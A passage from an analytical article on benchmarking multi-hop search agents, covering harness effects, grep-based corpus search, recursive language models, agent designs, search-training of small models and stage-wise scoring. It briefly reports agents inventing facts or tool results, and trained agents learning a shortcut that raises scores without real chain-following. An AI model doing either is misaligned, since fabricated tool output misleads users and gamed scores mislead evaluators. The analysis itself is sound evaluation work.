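| PI | 19 | 38 |

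Claude's 19-task deficit in PI is too large to be luck, though its five-task lead in OpenHands could be. The transcripts suggest mundane causes. PI's terminal has no default time limit, so a command that hangs blocks the whole run, which happened in 34 runs across two benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands. OpenHands has the opposite problem of ending a run after repeated identical failures, which cut off 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 was resending an edit command with a required part missing.

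*When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. A changed ranking therefore shows that the conditions measure different things, but the difference may be as mundane as a habit of setting time limits, and only the error analysis can identify it.

### A terminal in place of a search engine

In direct corpus interaction (DCI), an agent gets the documents as plain files and searches them from a command line, without an index or a ranked list. It mainly uses grep, which prints every line that contains a given pattern, and it can chain commands together. To find the 1960s novel by a trained vet, it could list every file that contains "veterinary", keep the ones that also contain "novelist", and print the few lines around each match. It couldn't do this with a search engine that returns five excerpts per query.

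Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, tested DCI on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% with a dense retriever and 80.0% with terminal tools, at about 29% lower cost. But the terminal version ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has its own prompts and way of managing a long history. The 11-point gain therefore combines the effects of the terminal and a better harness.

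A second agent, built on the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano, has a minimal harness, which makes the comparison somewhat cleaner. These results are from a sample of 100 questions.

| GPT-5.4 nano's tools | Tool calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 search | 19 | 32% |
| Dense search | 18 | 45% |
| grep and file reading only | 19 | 61% |
| Full terminal | 35 | 73% |

With only grep and file reading, the agent scored 16 points higher than with dense search while making about the same number of tool calls, so persistence can't explain that gain. Persistence may explain some of the further 12 points the agent gained with the full terminal, since it then made nearly twice as many calls.

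The 100 sampled questions seem easier than the full set. With the settings from the main results, the terminal agent scored 77% on them and 62.9% on all 830. Changing only how the harness trims old results moved the score between 69% and 77%, so differences of a few points in this table are not meaningful. The 28-point gap between dense search and the full terminal is too large to be noise, but it might be smaller on the full set.

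The agents also failed differently. GPT-5.4 nano came across only 28.0% of the gold documents on average with a terminal, against 56.7% with dense search, yet it answered far more questions correctly with the terminal. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the terminal agent gets more out of each document it finds. They say questions usually have one to four gold documents, so they are probably counting only documents that contain the answer. If so, an agent needs only one of them, and finding the rest adds little. The agents came across at least one about equally often, on 70% of questions with the terminal and 74% with dense search. The terminal agent answered 73% of questions correctly, so at least three of its correct answers came from a page not marked as gold, from memory or from a guess.

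Sonnet's results point the same way. It answered 176 questions correctly with the terminal that it missed with dense search, and the reverse happened on 76. In 59 of the 176, the search agent had found every gold document. These cases are the best evidence that the search interface was an obstacle, since the agent had found the right documents and the model could evidently answer the questions. However, a document counts as found if any excerpt from it appeared, so in some of the 59 cases the agent may never have seen the sentence it needed.

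An agent with a terminal also has to guess the words on the page, because grep doesn't match by meaning as a dense retriever does. Its score therefore reflects the model's search skill more than a score with a fixed retriever does. Terminal scores also depend heavily on the size of the collection. When Li, Zhang and colleagues doubled the BrowseComp-Plus collection to 200,000 documents, Sonnet's accuracy on a 100-question sample fell by 13.6 points and its tool calls rose from about 39 to 87 per question. With 400,000 documents, Sonnet scored 37.5%, and 20 runs hit the limit on tool calls.

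A retriever still helps at the ordinary size. *Dr-DCI* (2026) describes an agent that uses a retriever to pull promising documents into a small workspace, then searches the workspace with terminal commands. The agent scored 71.2% on all 830 questions, 8.3 points more than an agent with only the terminal. *AtlasNav* (2026) compares the same two designs on GPT-5.6 Luna by the stage at which evidence goes missing. With the retriever, more of the evidence never came up (9.6% against 6.8%), but less was left unopened (10.8% against 12.9%). By the time the agent had to locate the relevant passage, the two had lost almost the same share, about 16%, so similar totals can come from different mistakes.

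The results on older multi-hop sets look more dramatic but are less informative. Sonnet with a terminal answered 88% of HotpotQA questions, 82% of 2WikiMultiHopQA and 74% of MuSiQue, while the best search agent in the comparison scored 58%, 56% and 24%. But that agent runs on an open model with 14 billion parameters, so the comparison changes both the model and the tool, and Sonnet probably remembers many of the facts. Each score also comes from 50 questions, so its margin of error is roughly 9 to 14 points. *GrepSeek* (2026) is a fairer comparison because its terminal agent and its baselines share the same model family, Qwen3.5. The terminal agent beat the best dense-retrieval agent by a statistically significant margin, so at least some of the advantage comes from the tool.

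Whether grep or dense search scores higher can depend on seemingly minor details of the harness. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten pairings of harness and model on 116 questions about long chat histories. When the harness put the results straight into the conversation, grep beat dense search in all ten. When it saved the results to a file for the model to open, dense search won in five. That change alone lowered GPT-5.4's score with grep from 93.1% to 55.2%. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in the researchers' own harness and 76.7% in Claude Code. The researchers' harness also starts every run by showing the model 15 results from a dense search, so even its "grep-only" scores partly reflect dense retrieval.

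### A long text as a variable

A model can also use code to examine a long text instead of reading it directly. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), a Python session holds the text as a variable, and the model's prompt contains only the text's length, a short opening piece and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code that inspects the text, splits it and, where useful, calls a language model on the pieces. The code stores the results in other variables, which keeps the model's own context short.

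Take an Oolong-style question: how many of these 2,000 text messages are spam? With this method, a model can write something like the following.

```python
messages = text.splitlines()
count = 0
for i in range(0, len(messages), 50):
    batch = "\n".join(messages[i:i+50])
    labels = ask_model("Label each line 'spam' or 'ok':\n" + batch)
    count += labels.splitlines().count("spam")
print(count)
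```

The program makes 40 calls, each on 50 messages, and Python adds up the labels, so no single call has to process all 2,000 messages. The model still has to label short messages and recognize that the task can be split this way. Composition, in the narrow sense of combining the 2,000 labels into one number, is now arithmetic that Python does without error.

The question still isn't easy, because Oolong's scoring is strict. If the called model mislabels one message in a hundred, as often in one direction as in the other, it makes 20 mistakes. Most of them cancel out, and the final count is typically off by four or five. Under Oolong's formula, the average score would be about 0.45. If all 20 mistakes went the same way, the score would be close to zero. So the benchmark now mostly tests whether the model labels messages consistently.

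Without the line that calls a model, the program has to find spam by looking for words such as "free" or "winner". Zhang and colleagues, who used 50 Oolong tasks of about 131,000 tokens, saw models fall back on such keywords.

| How the model works on the text | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it in the prompt | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Writes code, with no calls to a model | 36.0 | 43.5 |
| Writes code that calls a model on pieces | 56.0 | 48.0 |
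| As above, and the called models can do the same | 56.5 | 26.0 |

GPT-5 did no better with code alone than by reading, but gained 12 points over reading once its code could call a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. The order of the two models also changes, with Qwen3-Coder ahead in the second row. With 50 tasks, a gap of 7.5 points is well within chance, but the 30-point gap in the last row is not. Zhang and colleagues trace that gap to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which each extra layer of calls passes on. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also found that deeper layers led to redundant calls and badly formatted answers.

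Multi-hop search questions show a different pattern. Zhang and colleagues also tested 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, each with 1,000 documents that always included the right ones. GPT-5 scored 51.0% with a BM25 search tool, 88.0% with code alone and 91.3% when the code could call a model. Most of the gain came from letting GPT-5 look through the documents freely, and having a model read the pieces added only about three points. These scores aren't comparable with others on BrowseComp-Plus, because the collection is a hundredth of the usual size. GPT-5 stayed between 23 and 47 points ahead of Qwen3-Coder in every condition where both models could access the documents. For these questions, code access seems to help by removing an obstacle to reaching the documents.

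Whether to let a model write a program for Oolong's counting questions depends on why someone uses the benchmark. It makes sense for a company that wants accurate counts over its records, but not for someone measuring whether a model can keep track of 2,000 items in its own context, because the program would do the tracking.

### Five agent designs, three models

Most comparisons of tools use one or two models, which is too few to test rank order. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) tests each of five agent designs with three models on four benchmarks. In ReAct, the agent reasons in text and calls one tool at a time. CodeAct does the same by writing code, and in Deep Research a manager agent hands parts of the task to search agents. The other two designs are recursive language models and the paper's own agent, DOLORES, which splits a question into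 small steps and chooses code, a single model call or a further split for each one.

Here are the scores of two of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the invented-world benchmarks SynthWorlds and PhantomWiki.

| Design | SynthWorlds, Qwen3-32B | SynthWorlds, Llama-3.3-70B | PhantomWiki, Qwen3-32B | PhantomWiki, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.228 | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.244 |
| CodeAct | 0.281 | 0.480 | 0.252 | 0.381 |
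| Deep Research | 0.275 | 0.308 | 0.212 | 0.160 |
| Recursive language model | 0.169 | 0.401 | 0.160 | 0.270 |
| DOLORES | 0.346 | 0.359 | 0.369 | 0.512 |

The order of the models is fairly stable. Including the third model, Qwen3-8B, and the other two benchmarks, DeepSearchQA and the Dungeons & Dragons half of Oolong, 18 combinations of design and benchmark have scores for all three models. In 15 of them, the models finish in the usual order for that benchmark. The exceptions are Deep Research on PhantomWiki and DeepSearchQA, and the recursive method on Oolong, where all three scores are within about 0.01 of each other.

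Changing the benchmark changes the ranking of the models more reliably than changing the tools does. Llama usually leads on the invented worlds, but on DeepSearchQA, a set of research questions, Qwen3-32B beat it with every agent design. The size of the gap between models varies much more across agents than their order does. On SynthWorlds, Llama leads Qwen3-32B by 20 points with CodeAct and by one point with DOLORES.

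DOLORES had the highest score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. It used about 13 times as many tokens as the other designs on average, but the extra computation doesn't seem to explain its higher scores. When the researchers ran the best competing design repeatedly until it had used as many tokens as DOLORES, and took the majority answer, that design's score changed by at most 0.024.

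The worked examples in DOLORES's prompt matter far more. For each benchmark, the researchers made up two or three typical tasks, wrote down how they would solve them, and turned those solutions into five to ten examples of how to split a question. Without the examples, Qwen3-32B's scores fell by about 70% on average, and its score on SynthWorlds fell from 0.346 to 0.041, well below every rival design. With general advice on how to split a task, scores were even lower than with no advice.

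DOLORES's advantage thus comes largely from people who knew the benchmark and worked out in advance how to break its questions down. If reasoning includes planning the steps, this is the clearest case here of a tool replacing the skill under test. The remaining designs are better evidence about the models. In a sample of Qwen3-32B's failures across all the designs, the most common fault was giving up too early (78% of cases), followed by inventing facts or tool results (45%). Splitting a task only helps if the model makes the pieces small enough, and in some recursive runs on Oolong the model handed a large counting job to a model it called, which miscounted.

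### Training a small model to search

When training raises a model's score and its tools stay the same, the gain may also come from either better reasoning or better search habits. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, by rewarding it for correct answers to research questions. During training, the model searched a stored collection of web pages, which cost about 260 times less than live search. The trained model averaged 49.3 over ten research benchmarks, against 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent. It came within 0.9 points of Qwen3.5-397B, a general model almost a hundred times its size.

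A model with four billion parameters stores far fewer facts than one with 397 billion, and it very probably combines them less well. If the two score about the same on average, the ten benchmarks must reward something else that training can easily supply, and search skill is the obvious candidate. In support of this, Chen, Faria and colleagues found that a model trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and was more accurate on the live web than one trained with a strong retriever, apparently because it had learned to keep trying.

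The comparison is limited because the specialist and the generalist differ in size, stored knowledge and training. An average over ten benchmarks can also hide a large lead for the big model on those that need more composition. On BrowseComp the small model scored 44.6%, about half of what the strongest agents now reach, so its training didn't supply everything the task requires.

Kabra and colleagues make it easier to rule out learned facts as an explanation for the gains. They trained four small models in PhantomEnvironments, fictional worlds built from PhantomWiki, and tested them on six multi-hop question sets on other subjects, mostly real ones. During training, each model searched the worlds' articles to answer about 55,000 questions with chains of up to seven hops, such as "the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice". Here are the F1 scores before and after training on three of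 the six sets.

| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | SynthWorlds, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2 → 64.1 | 24.5 → 44.7 | 15.6 → 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 → 60.9 | 21.9 → 39.4 | 9.9 → 34.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 36.1 → 47.6 | 17.9 → 27.2 | 10.3 → 18.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8 → 55.8 | 9.4 → 35.9 | 3.8 → 27.0 |

Facts about Alice's family can't help a model answer a HotpotQA question, so the gains must come from skill. Llama started far behind Phi-4-mini on every set and finished ahead on five of the six, although its lead on FRAMES is small enough to be chance. Llama's low scores before training were therefore a poor guide to what it could do, most likely because it didn't know how to use the search tool. This is good evidence for the obstacle reading. But the training rewarded only the final answer, so it may also have taught the models to follow chains. Testing the models with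 the evidence supplied, both before and after training, would separate the two effects.

After the same amount of training, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7 on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue when trained on real Wikipedia questions, and 52.2 when trained in fictional worlds. The fictional training did better on SynthWorlds and FRAMES, which use newer Wikipedia material. The results probably differ because facts learned from Wikipedia questions help on the older benchmarks. This fits the SynthWorlds results, where the gap between real and invented names grew from 8 points to 11 with the real questions and shrank to zero with the fictional ones.

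Such training partly teaches models to write better queries. *SearchSkill* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had the same retriever, allowing up to five searches for those that could search repeatedly. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model answered 26.0% of questions correctly with no search and 23.0% after a single search on the question, so plain retrieval didn't help. A version that had learned to search by trial and error reached 40.5%, and one trained to choose from a set of written search procedures, such as finding the unnamed link first, reached 47.0%. That version copied the question into its first query less often and aimed more queries at one hop at a time. However, GPT-5.4 wrote those procedures. When the 7B model wrote its own, it averaged 38.6% over seven question sets, almost the same as the 38.7% from trial and error.

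Training can also teach a model to avoid following a chain of hops. Kabra and colleagues tried adding descriptive details to their fictional questions, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?" The agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box, because a rare hobby often led the retriever straight to the right article, even though the details should have made the questions harder. They stopped breaking questions into hops and scored worse on real questions. BrowseComp's questions also include many rare details about their answers, so an agent trained on similar questions could learn the same shortcut and score higher without getting better at following a chain.

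## Scoring each stage of an agent's run

An agent that pastes the whole question into the search box and lands on the right article scores the same as one that works through every hop. To distinguish them, some benchmarks log each page an agent opens and score finding evidence separately from combining it. In the formula A = r·c + (1 − r)·g, *r* is how often the agent finds the evidence, *c* is its accuracy when it does, and *g* is its accuracy when it doesn't. These benchmarks estimate both *r* and *c* from the same run, whereas a supplied-evidence test estimates only *c*. The two methods give different results about where agents fail.

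### Pages that open one at a time

*Demystifying Deep Search* introduced the WebDetective benchmark in October 2025. One of its questions is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" On ordinary Wikipedia, an agent could skip the intended route, because some unrelated page may mention both father and son. WebDetective hides the names along the route, so an agent can discover each one only by visiting the page before it. For example, the agent can find Kane's stepmother, Nicole, only from his brother Chad's page.

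Hiding names is useful only if each link is necessary. The automatic checks tested this by asking one model, Qwen3-235B, each question with and without each piece of evidence. Two researchers then read about 450 questions that had passed and rejected more than half, often because the chain had a logical gap or didn't address the question. Automatic checks of this kind evidently miss many faulty questions. Of the 200 questions the researchers kept, 86% need two or three hops.

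The researchers first decide whether an agent had sufficient knowledge to answer a question. It did if it visited every page in the chain. If it missed one, they ask the model for the missing fact directly ("Kane Cornes has brother ___") and count a correct reply as if the agent had found it. An agent also had sufficient knowledge if a language-model judge can answer the question from the pages it visited, whatever route it took. The search score is the share of questions with sufficient knowledge, plus a small credit for questions the agent answered correctly without it, provided that it searched and used no more hops than the intended route. An agent can therefore raise its search score with facts it never looked up.

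The knowledge-use score is an F1. Let *S* be the number of questions with sufficient knowledge, *T* the number the agent tried to answer, and *C* the number of questions with sufficient knowledge that it got right.

Knowledge use = 2C / (S + T)

GPT-5 scored 80.0 on search but only 49.6 on knowledge use, and it answered only 50.5% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 had the best knowledge-use score of the 25 models, at 56.2. *Demystifying Deep Search* concludes that combining evidence is the main limit on every model. All the models date from 2025 (Grok 4 from July and GPT-5 from August), so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

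The published percentages are precise enough to work back to the counts behind them.

| Model | Questions with sufficient knowledge | Correct among those | Correct among the rest | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 142 | 83 (58%) | 29 of 58 (50%) | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 158 | 88 (56%) | 13 of 42 (31%) | 50.5% |
| Grok 4 | 148 | 84 (57%) | 17 of 52 (33%) | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 145 | 41 (28%) | 2 of 55 (4%) | 21.5% |

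GPT-5 correctly answered 56% of the questions for which it had sufficient knowledge, a poor rate. But o3-Pro correctly answered half of the questions for which it supposedly lacked the knowledge, and gpt-oss-120B answered 24% of all questions correctly while having sufficient knowledge for only 16%. Some of these may be lucky guesses, though more likely the sufficiency test misses part of what the agents knew.

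The knowledge-use score also falls when a model guesses. GPT-5 tried to answer 197 of the 200 questions, so it would have scored 89 even if it had correctly answered all 158 for which it had sufficient knowledge. The "generation score" averages knowledge use with a score for declining to answer when knowledge is insufficient, then multiplies the result by the share of questions with sufficient knowledge. GPT-5 scored 23, and *Demystifying Deep Search* contrasts that with the model's 79% knowledge sufficiency to argue that combining information is the bottleneck. But if GPT-5 had combined information perfectly and declined just as often, it would have scored only about 39, so most of that contrast comes from how the score is built.

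### Reading papers on a budget

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measures finding and combining information more directly. The agent starts from one computer-science paper, follows citations to the gold papers that hold the answer, and then picks one of four options. Of the 1,011 questions, 568 have one gold paper and 443 have two. In just over half of the questions, the route to a gold paper passes through an intermediate paper.

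The agent has seven tools, which let it search by keyword, look up a paper's details, list its references, list its sections, read a section, write itself a note and submit an answer. Reading a section uses five of the agent's 30 points, and each of the other lookups uses one, so an agent that reads six sections can't look anything else up. A run also ends after 20 turns or 200,000 tokens. If the agent hasn't submitted an answer by then, the question counts as wrong.

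Recall here is the share of questions on which the agent read at least one section of *every* gold paper. The conversion rate is its accuracy on those questions. For six of the 19 models, the table shows both measures on the two-paper questions and accuracy on all 1,011 questions.

| Model | Recall | Conversion | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Pro | 75.2% | 97.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 85.5% | 77.5% |
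| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.1% | 86.1% | 64.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 56.9% | 50.4% | 44.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 55.3% | 46.5% | 41.3% |

Gemma found both papers slightly less often than Kimi and MiniMax did, but was far more likely to answer correctly once it had. Gemma would gain most from better navigation, while Kimi and MiniMax would gain more from making better use of what they read.

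Gemma's figures come from the best of three runs. Its accuracy was 64.8% in that run and about 58% in the other two, and its conversion rate over all questions ranged from 68.5% to 79.5% across the three runs. An 11-point drop in conversion rate would still leave it well ahead of Kimi on two-paper questions.

A low conversion rate can also mean that an agent didn't stop in time. Gemini-3 Flash ended 31% of its runs without an answer, nearly all because it ran out of tokens, and it converted only 64.4% of the two-paper questions. Kimi left about 10% of its questions unanswered, too few to explain most of its errors.

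### What the models knew already

The papers come from 2022 to 2025, so models probably saw many of them in training. Without tools, Gemini-3 Pro answered 73.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. Tools raised Gemini's score by 15.7 percentage points and GPT-5.3 codex's by 33.9, from 48.6%.

Ten of the 19 models scored below 25% without tools, including Kimi at 12.1%. One wrong option for each question is an answer that GPT-5.4 wrote without reading any paper, so a model relying on memory might find it convincing. Three models did worse with tools than without, including Gemini-3 Flash, which fell from 57.3% to 54.7%.

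Park and colleagues also removed only the keyword search from three models, leaving them to follow references.

| Model | No tools | No keyword search | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 codex | 48.6% | 79.3% | 82.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.7% | 54.8% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 18.3% | 53.3% | 56.4% |

Most of the gain from tools remained without keyword search, which added 3 to 10 points. Gemma gained the most from it, but that gain falls to about six points if its three full runs are averaged. AgentHop's recall therefore depends mostly on an agent's search skill in choosing which references to follow, and very little on a retriever.

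The published accuracies by question type also give *g*, the accuracy on questions where the agent did not read all the gold papers. These are the figures for two-paper questions.

| Model | r (recall) | c (conversion) | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 codex | 62.3% | 90.2% | 76% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.1% | 86.1% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 62.3% | 67.0% | 37% |

Codex answered about three in four of these questions correctly without reading both papers. In most of those runs it had read one of them, and it may have remembered the other. The answer options may also help, since the wrong ones draw on one paper or none, so an answer that joins two papers could stand out. Whatever the cause, many of the two-paper questions don't need both papers. The filters could not have caught this, because they only checked whether models could answer from the starting paper. Dropping one gold paper at a time,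 as deletion tests do, would show how many questions need both.

A gold paper can also count as found when the agent read the wrong part of it. Across all 19 models, 14.3% of the runs that earned recall credit never opened a passage marked as evidence, yet 49.3% of those runs still ended in a correct answer. Runs that opened marked evidence were right about three quarters of the time.

### Better finders can look like worse readers

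A conversion rate covers only the questions whose evidence an agent found, and those may be the easier ones. For example, suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and any agent holding the evidence answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. A weak searcher that finds the evidence for 45 easy questions and 5 hard ones has a conversion rate of 86%. A strong searcher that finds it for 45 easy and 45 hard ones has a rate of 70%, even though the two are equally good at combining evidence.

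Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 fit this pattern. Opus found more papers but converted less often, and Park and colleagues describe it as the better retriever and Sonnet as the better synthesiser. However, Sonnet's conversion rate on two-paper questions was only 3.6 points higher, and Opus reached both papers on 78 more questions. If those additional questions were harder than average, that could explain Sonnet's higher rate.

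A fair comparison uses only questions for which both models found the papers, and Park and colleagues ran it for some pairs of models. Gemini-3 Pro and Sonnet had 226 two-paper questions in common. Only Gemini was right on 20 of them and only Sonnet on three, so Gemini's lead is real. Sonnet's lead over GPT-5.4, 24 questions to 16, could easily be chance. The four models between Gemini-3 Pro and MiniMax in these tests can't be ranked by conversion.

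If agents mostly found papers for questions they could already answer, their closed-book accuracy on those questions would be unusually high. Based on the published figures, it was about 36.8% across the 11,072 runs with full recall. The expected figure, given the mix of models in those runs, is about 35.3% if finding the papers is unrelated to remembering the answer. So memory barely affects which questions end up in the conversion rate. This check doesn't cover questions that are hard for other reasons, such as a difficult comparison between two methods.

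Questions are also filtered before any agent runs. Park's team gave the starting paper and the gold papers to three models and dropped 434 questions on which the models could not agree on the marked answer. Some of those questions had faulty answers. Others may have been the questions where combining two papers is hardest, and removing those would raise every model's conversion rate.

### Which hop went wrong

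Recall and conversion don't show where on a chain an agent failed. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) built 1,305 questions by adding one hop at a time and kept the shorter versions. One chain starts by asking what type of church stood in Amherst, Victoria, by 1857 (Wesleyan). The two-hop version asks for the theological perspective associated with that church (Arminianism), the three-hop version for the theologian behind it (Jacobus Arminius), and the four-hop version for the place where he taught his sermons on the Epistle to the Romans (Amsterdam). If an agent answers the two-hop version but not the three-hop one, it probably failed at the third hop.

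GPT-5 matched the marked answer exactly on 22.6% of the four-hop chains. The longest version it got right averaged 2.4 hops, compared with 1.0 for GPT-4o. Each version is a separate run, though, so an agent may fail a short version by chance and pass a longer one.

The number of steps also differs between right and wrong answers. On four-hop chains, GPT-5 took 4.5 steps on average when it was right and 8.3 when it was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 took 4.2 when right and 2.8 when wrong, so it tended to stop too soon while GPT-5 kept going. Long runs may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. In the failures that You and colleagues examined in detail, the agent had usually gone wrong earlier, by splitting the question into the wrong steps. In one case it invented a sub-question that was not part of the original question. Every later search was then aimed at the wrong goal, but a recall score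 would show only that the evidence was missing.

In July 2026, Yao and colleagues proposed a framework for testing a model's decision about whether to search at all. It runs their questions in two ways. In one, the prompt contains all the evidence mixed with distractors, and the model has no search tool. In the other, the prompt leaves out some of the evidence, and the model can search for it in a small pool of documents.

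When all the evidence for a multi-hop question was at the start of the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly 78.9% of the time. When some of the evidence was missing, its accuracy fell to 10.3%, because it used the search tool in only 15.4% of attempts and otherwise answered from what it had. Kimi K2.6 searched in 38.5% of attempts and was right in 93.3% of those, but it never answered correctly without searching. Scoring only the attempts with a search would miss Kimi's frequent failure to search at all. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 13 questions with three attempts each, so they show that models can fail to search but give only a rough idea of how often.

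Stage scores can also miss documents whose value shows only later in a run. *Bridge Evidence* found many of these through deletion experiments, including a page that names Hawaii's sixth governor but not her party. WebDetective's sufficiency test covers both the intermediate pages and the last one, but an agent that lacks one link in the chain usually scores the same as one that lacks them all. AgentHop's recall counts only the papers that hold the answer, so an agent that reached the intermediate paper and then went wrong scores the same as one that never left the starting paper.

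### Why the two kinds of test disagree

GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly when it was given the evidence. On WebDetective, stronger models that had sufficient knowledge failed more than 40% of the time. At first sight, the first result suggests that combining facts is nearly solved, and the second that it is the main problem.

Newer models can't explain this, since GPT-4.1 is older than GPT-5. The date does affect how far to trust the low scores now, because Gemini-3 Pro's 97% conversion on AgentHop suggests that later models use evidence better. However, AgentHop has models pick from four options, which is easier than producing an answer.

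The hints in BrowseComp's questions are a more plausible cause. They describe the answer in detail, so a model with the right documents can check each clue. WebDetective's "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" has no such clues, so the model must work out that a stepmother's husband is relevant. WebDetective only includes questions that Qwen3-235B solved when given the evidence chain, so the plain wording didn't make the facts too hard to combine once someone had picked them out. But the chain is itself a hint, because a model given only three sentences, about a brother, a stepmother and a husband, no longer has to decide which relations matter.

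*Demystifying Deep Search* tested how the clutter in an agent's own context affects its answers. It took questions where a model had sufficient knowledge and gave the model only the intended pages it had visited, without the rest of its search history. GPT-5 had failed 70 of 158 such questions in the actual run. It got 52 of those right with only the intended pages, so clutter seems to have caused about three quarters of the failures. For Grok 4 and o3-Pro the share was over 60%. (The paper defines the rate of recovered questions as a share of failures, but its published figure for GPT-5 matches 52 of all 158 questions.)

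Yao's framework also supports this. Every question had to be answerable from the gold documents alone, but with distractors added, nine models got 60–84% of the multi-hop questions right when the gold documents came first and 51–76% when they were in the middle. Some distractors were deliberately misleading, such as an outdated version of a standard, so ordinary search results should reduce accuracy less.

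Qwen3-235B failed differently on WebDetective. In 92 of the 145 cases where it had sufficient knowledge, it couldn't answer even from the clean pages it had visited. The same model, or a slightly different version of it, had solved these questions with the full chain. This is probably because some of its "sufficient" knowledge was in its memory, and it didn't recall those facts until asked for them. If so, much of the low knowledge-use score reflects a failure to recall known facts, which a test that supplies the evidence never requires.

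The limit of 32,000 tokens per run may have made things worse. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 made about 23 searches with the word-matching retriever, and the excerpts alone could total 59,000 tokens. When *Demystifying Deep Search* varied the limit for Claude Opus 4.1, the only model it tested this way, accuracy levelled off beyond 32,000 tokens. But a higher limit also lets in more clutter, so the plateau doesn't rule out harm from either the limit or the clutter.

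The scoring method also matters, though probably less. In You and colleagues' tests, a language-model judge accepted 39.3% of GPT-5's answers to the four-hop chains, while exact match accepted 22.6%. That 17-point difference comes from grading alone, but the gap between WebDetective and the supplied-evidence tests is around 40 points. A judge may distort the results more when it decides whether knowledge was sufficient. It reads the visited pages without the failed searches around them, and its training may have covered some of the facts, so it can rate the evidence as sufficient even though the agent's task was harder than its own.

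These results are poor evidence that models can't combine facts, because they fit better with agents that lose track of useful facts among useless ones, or don't think to use something they know. Most of these failures count as reasoning failures only under the wide definition of reasoning, which includes choosing which of Chad's relatives to follow, the step that WebDetective was built to test. Asking the same questions in the same masked Wikipedia with the route spelled out, as in "the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes", would show how much of the difficulty comes from that choice.
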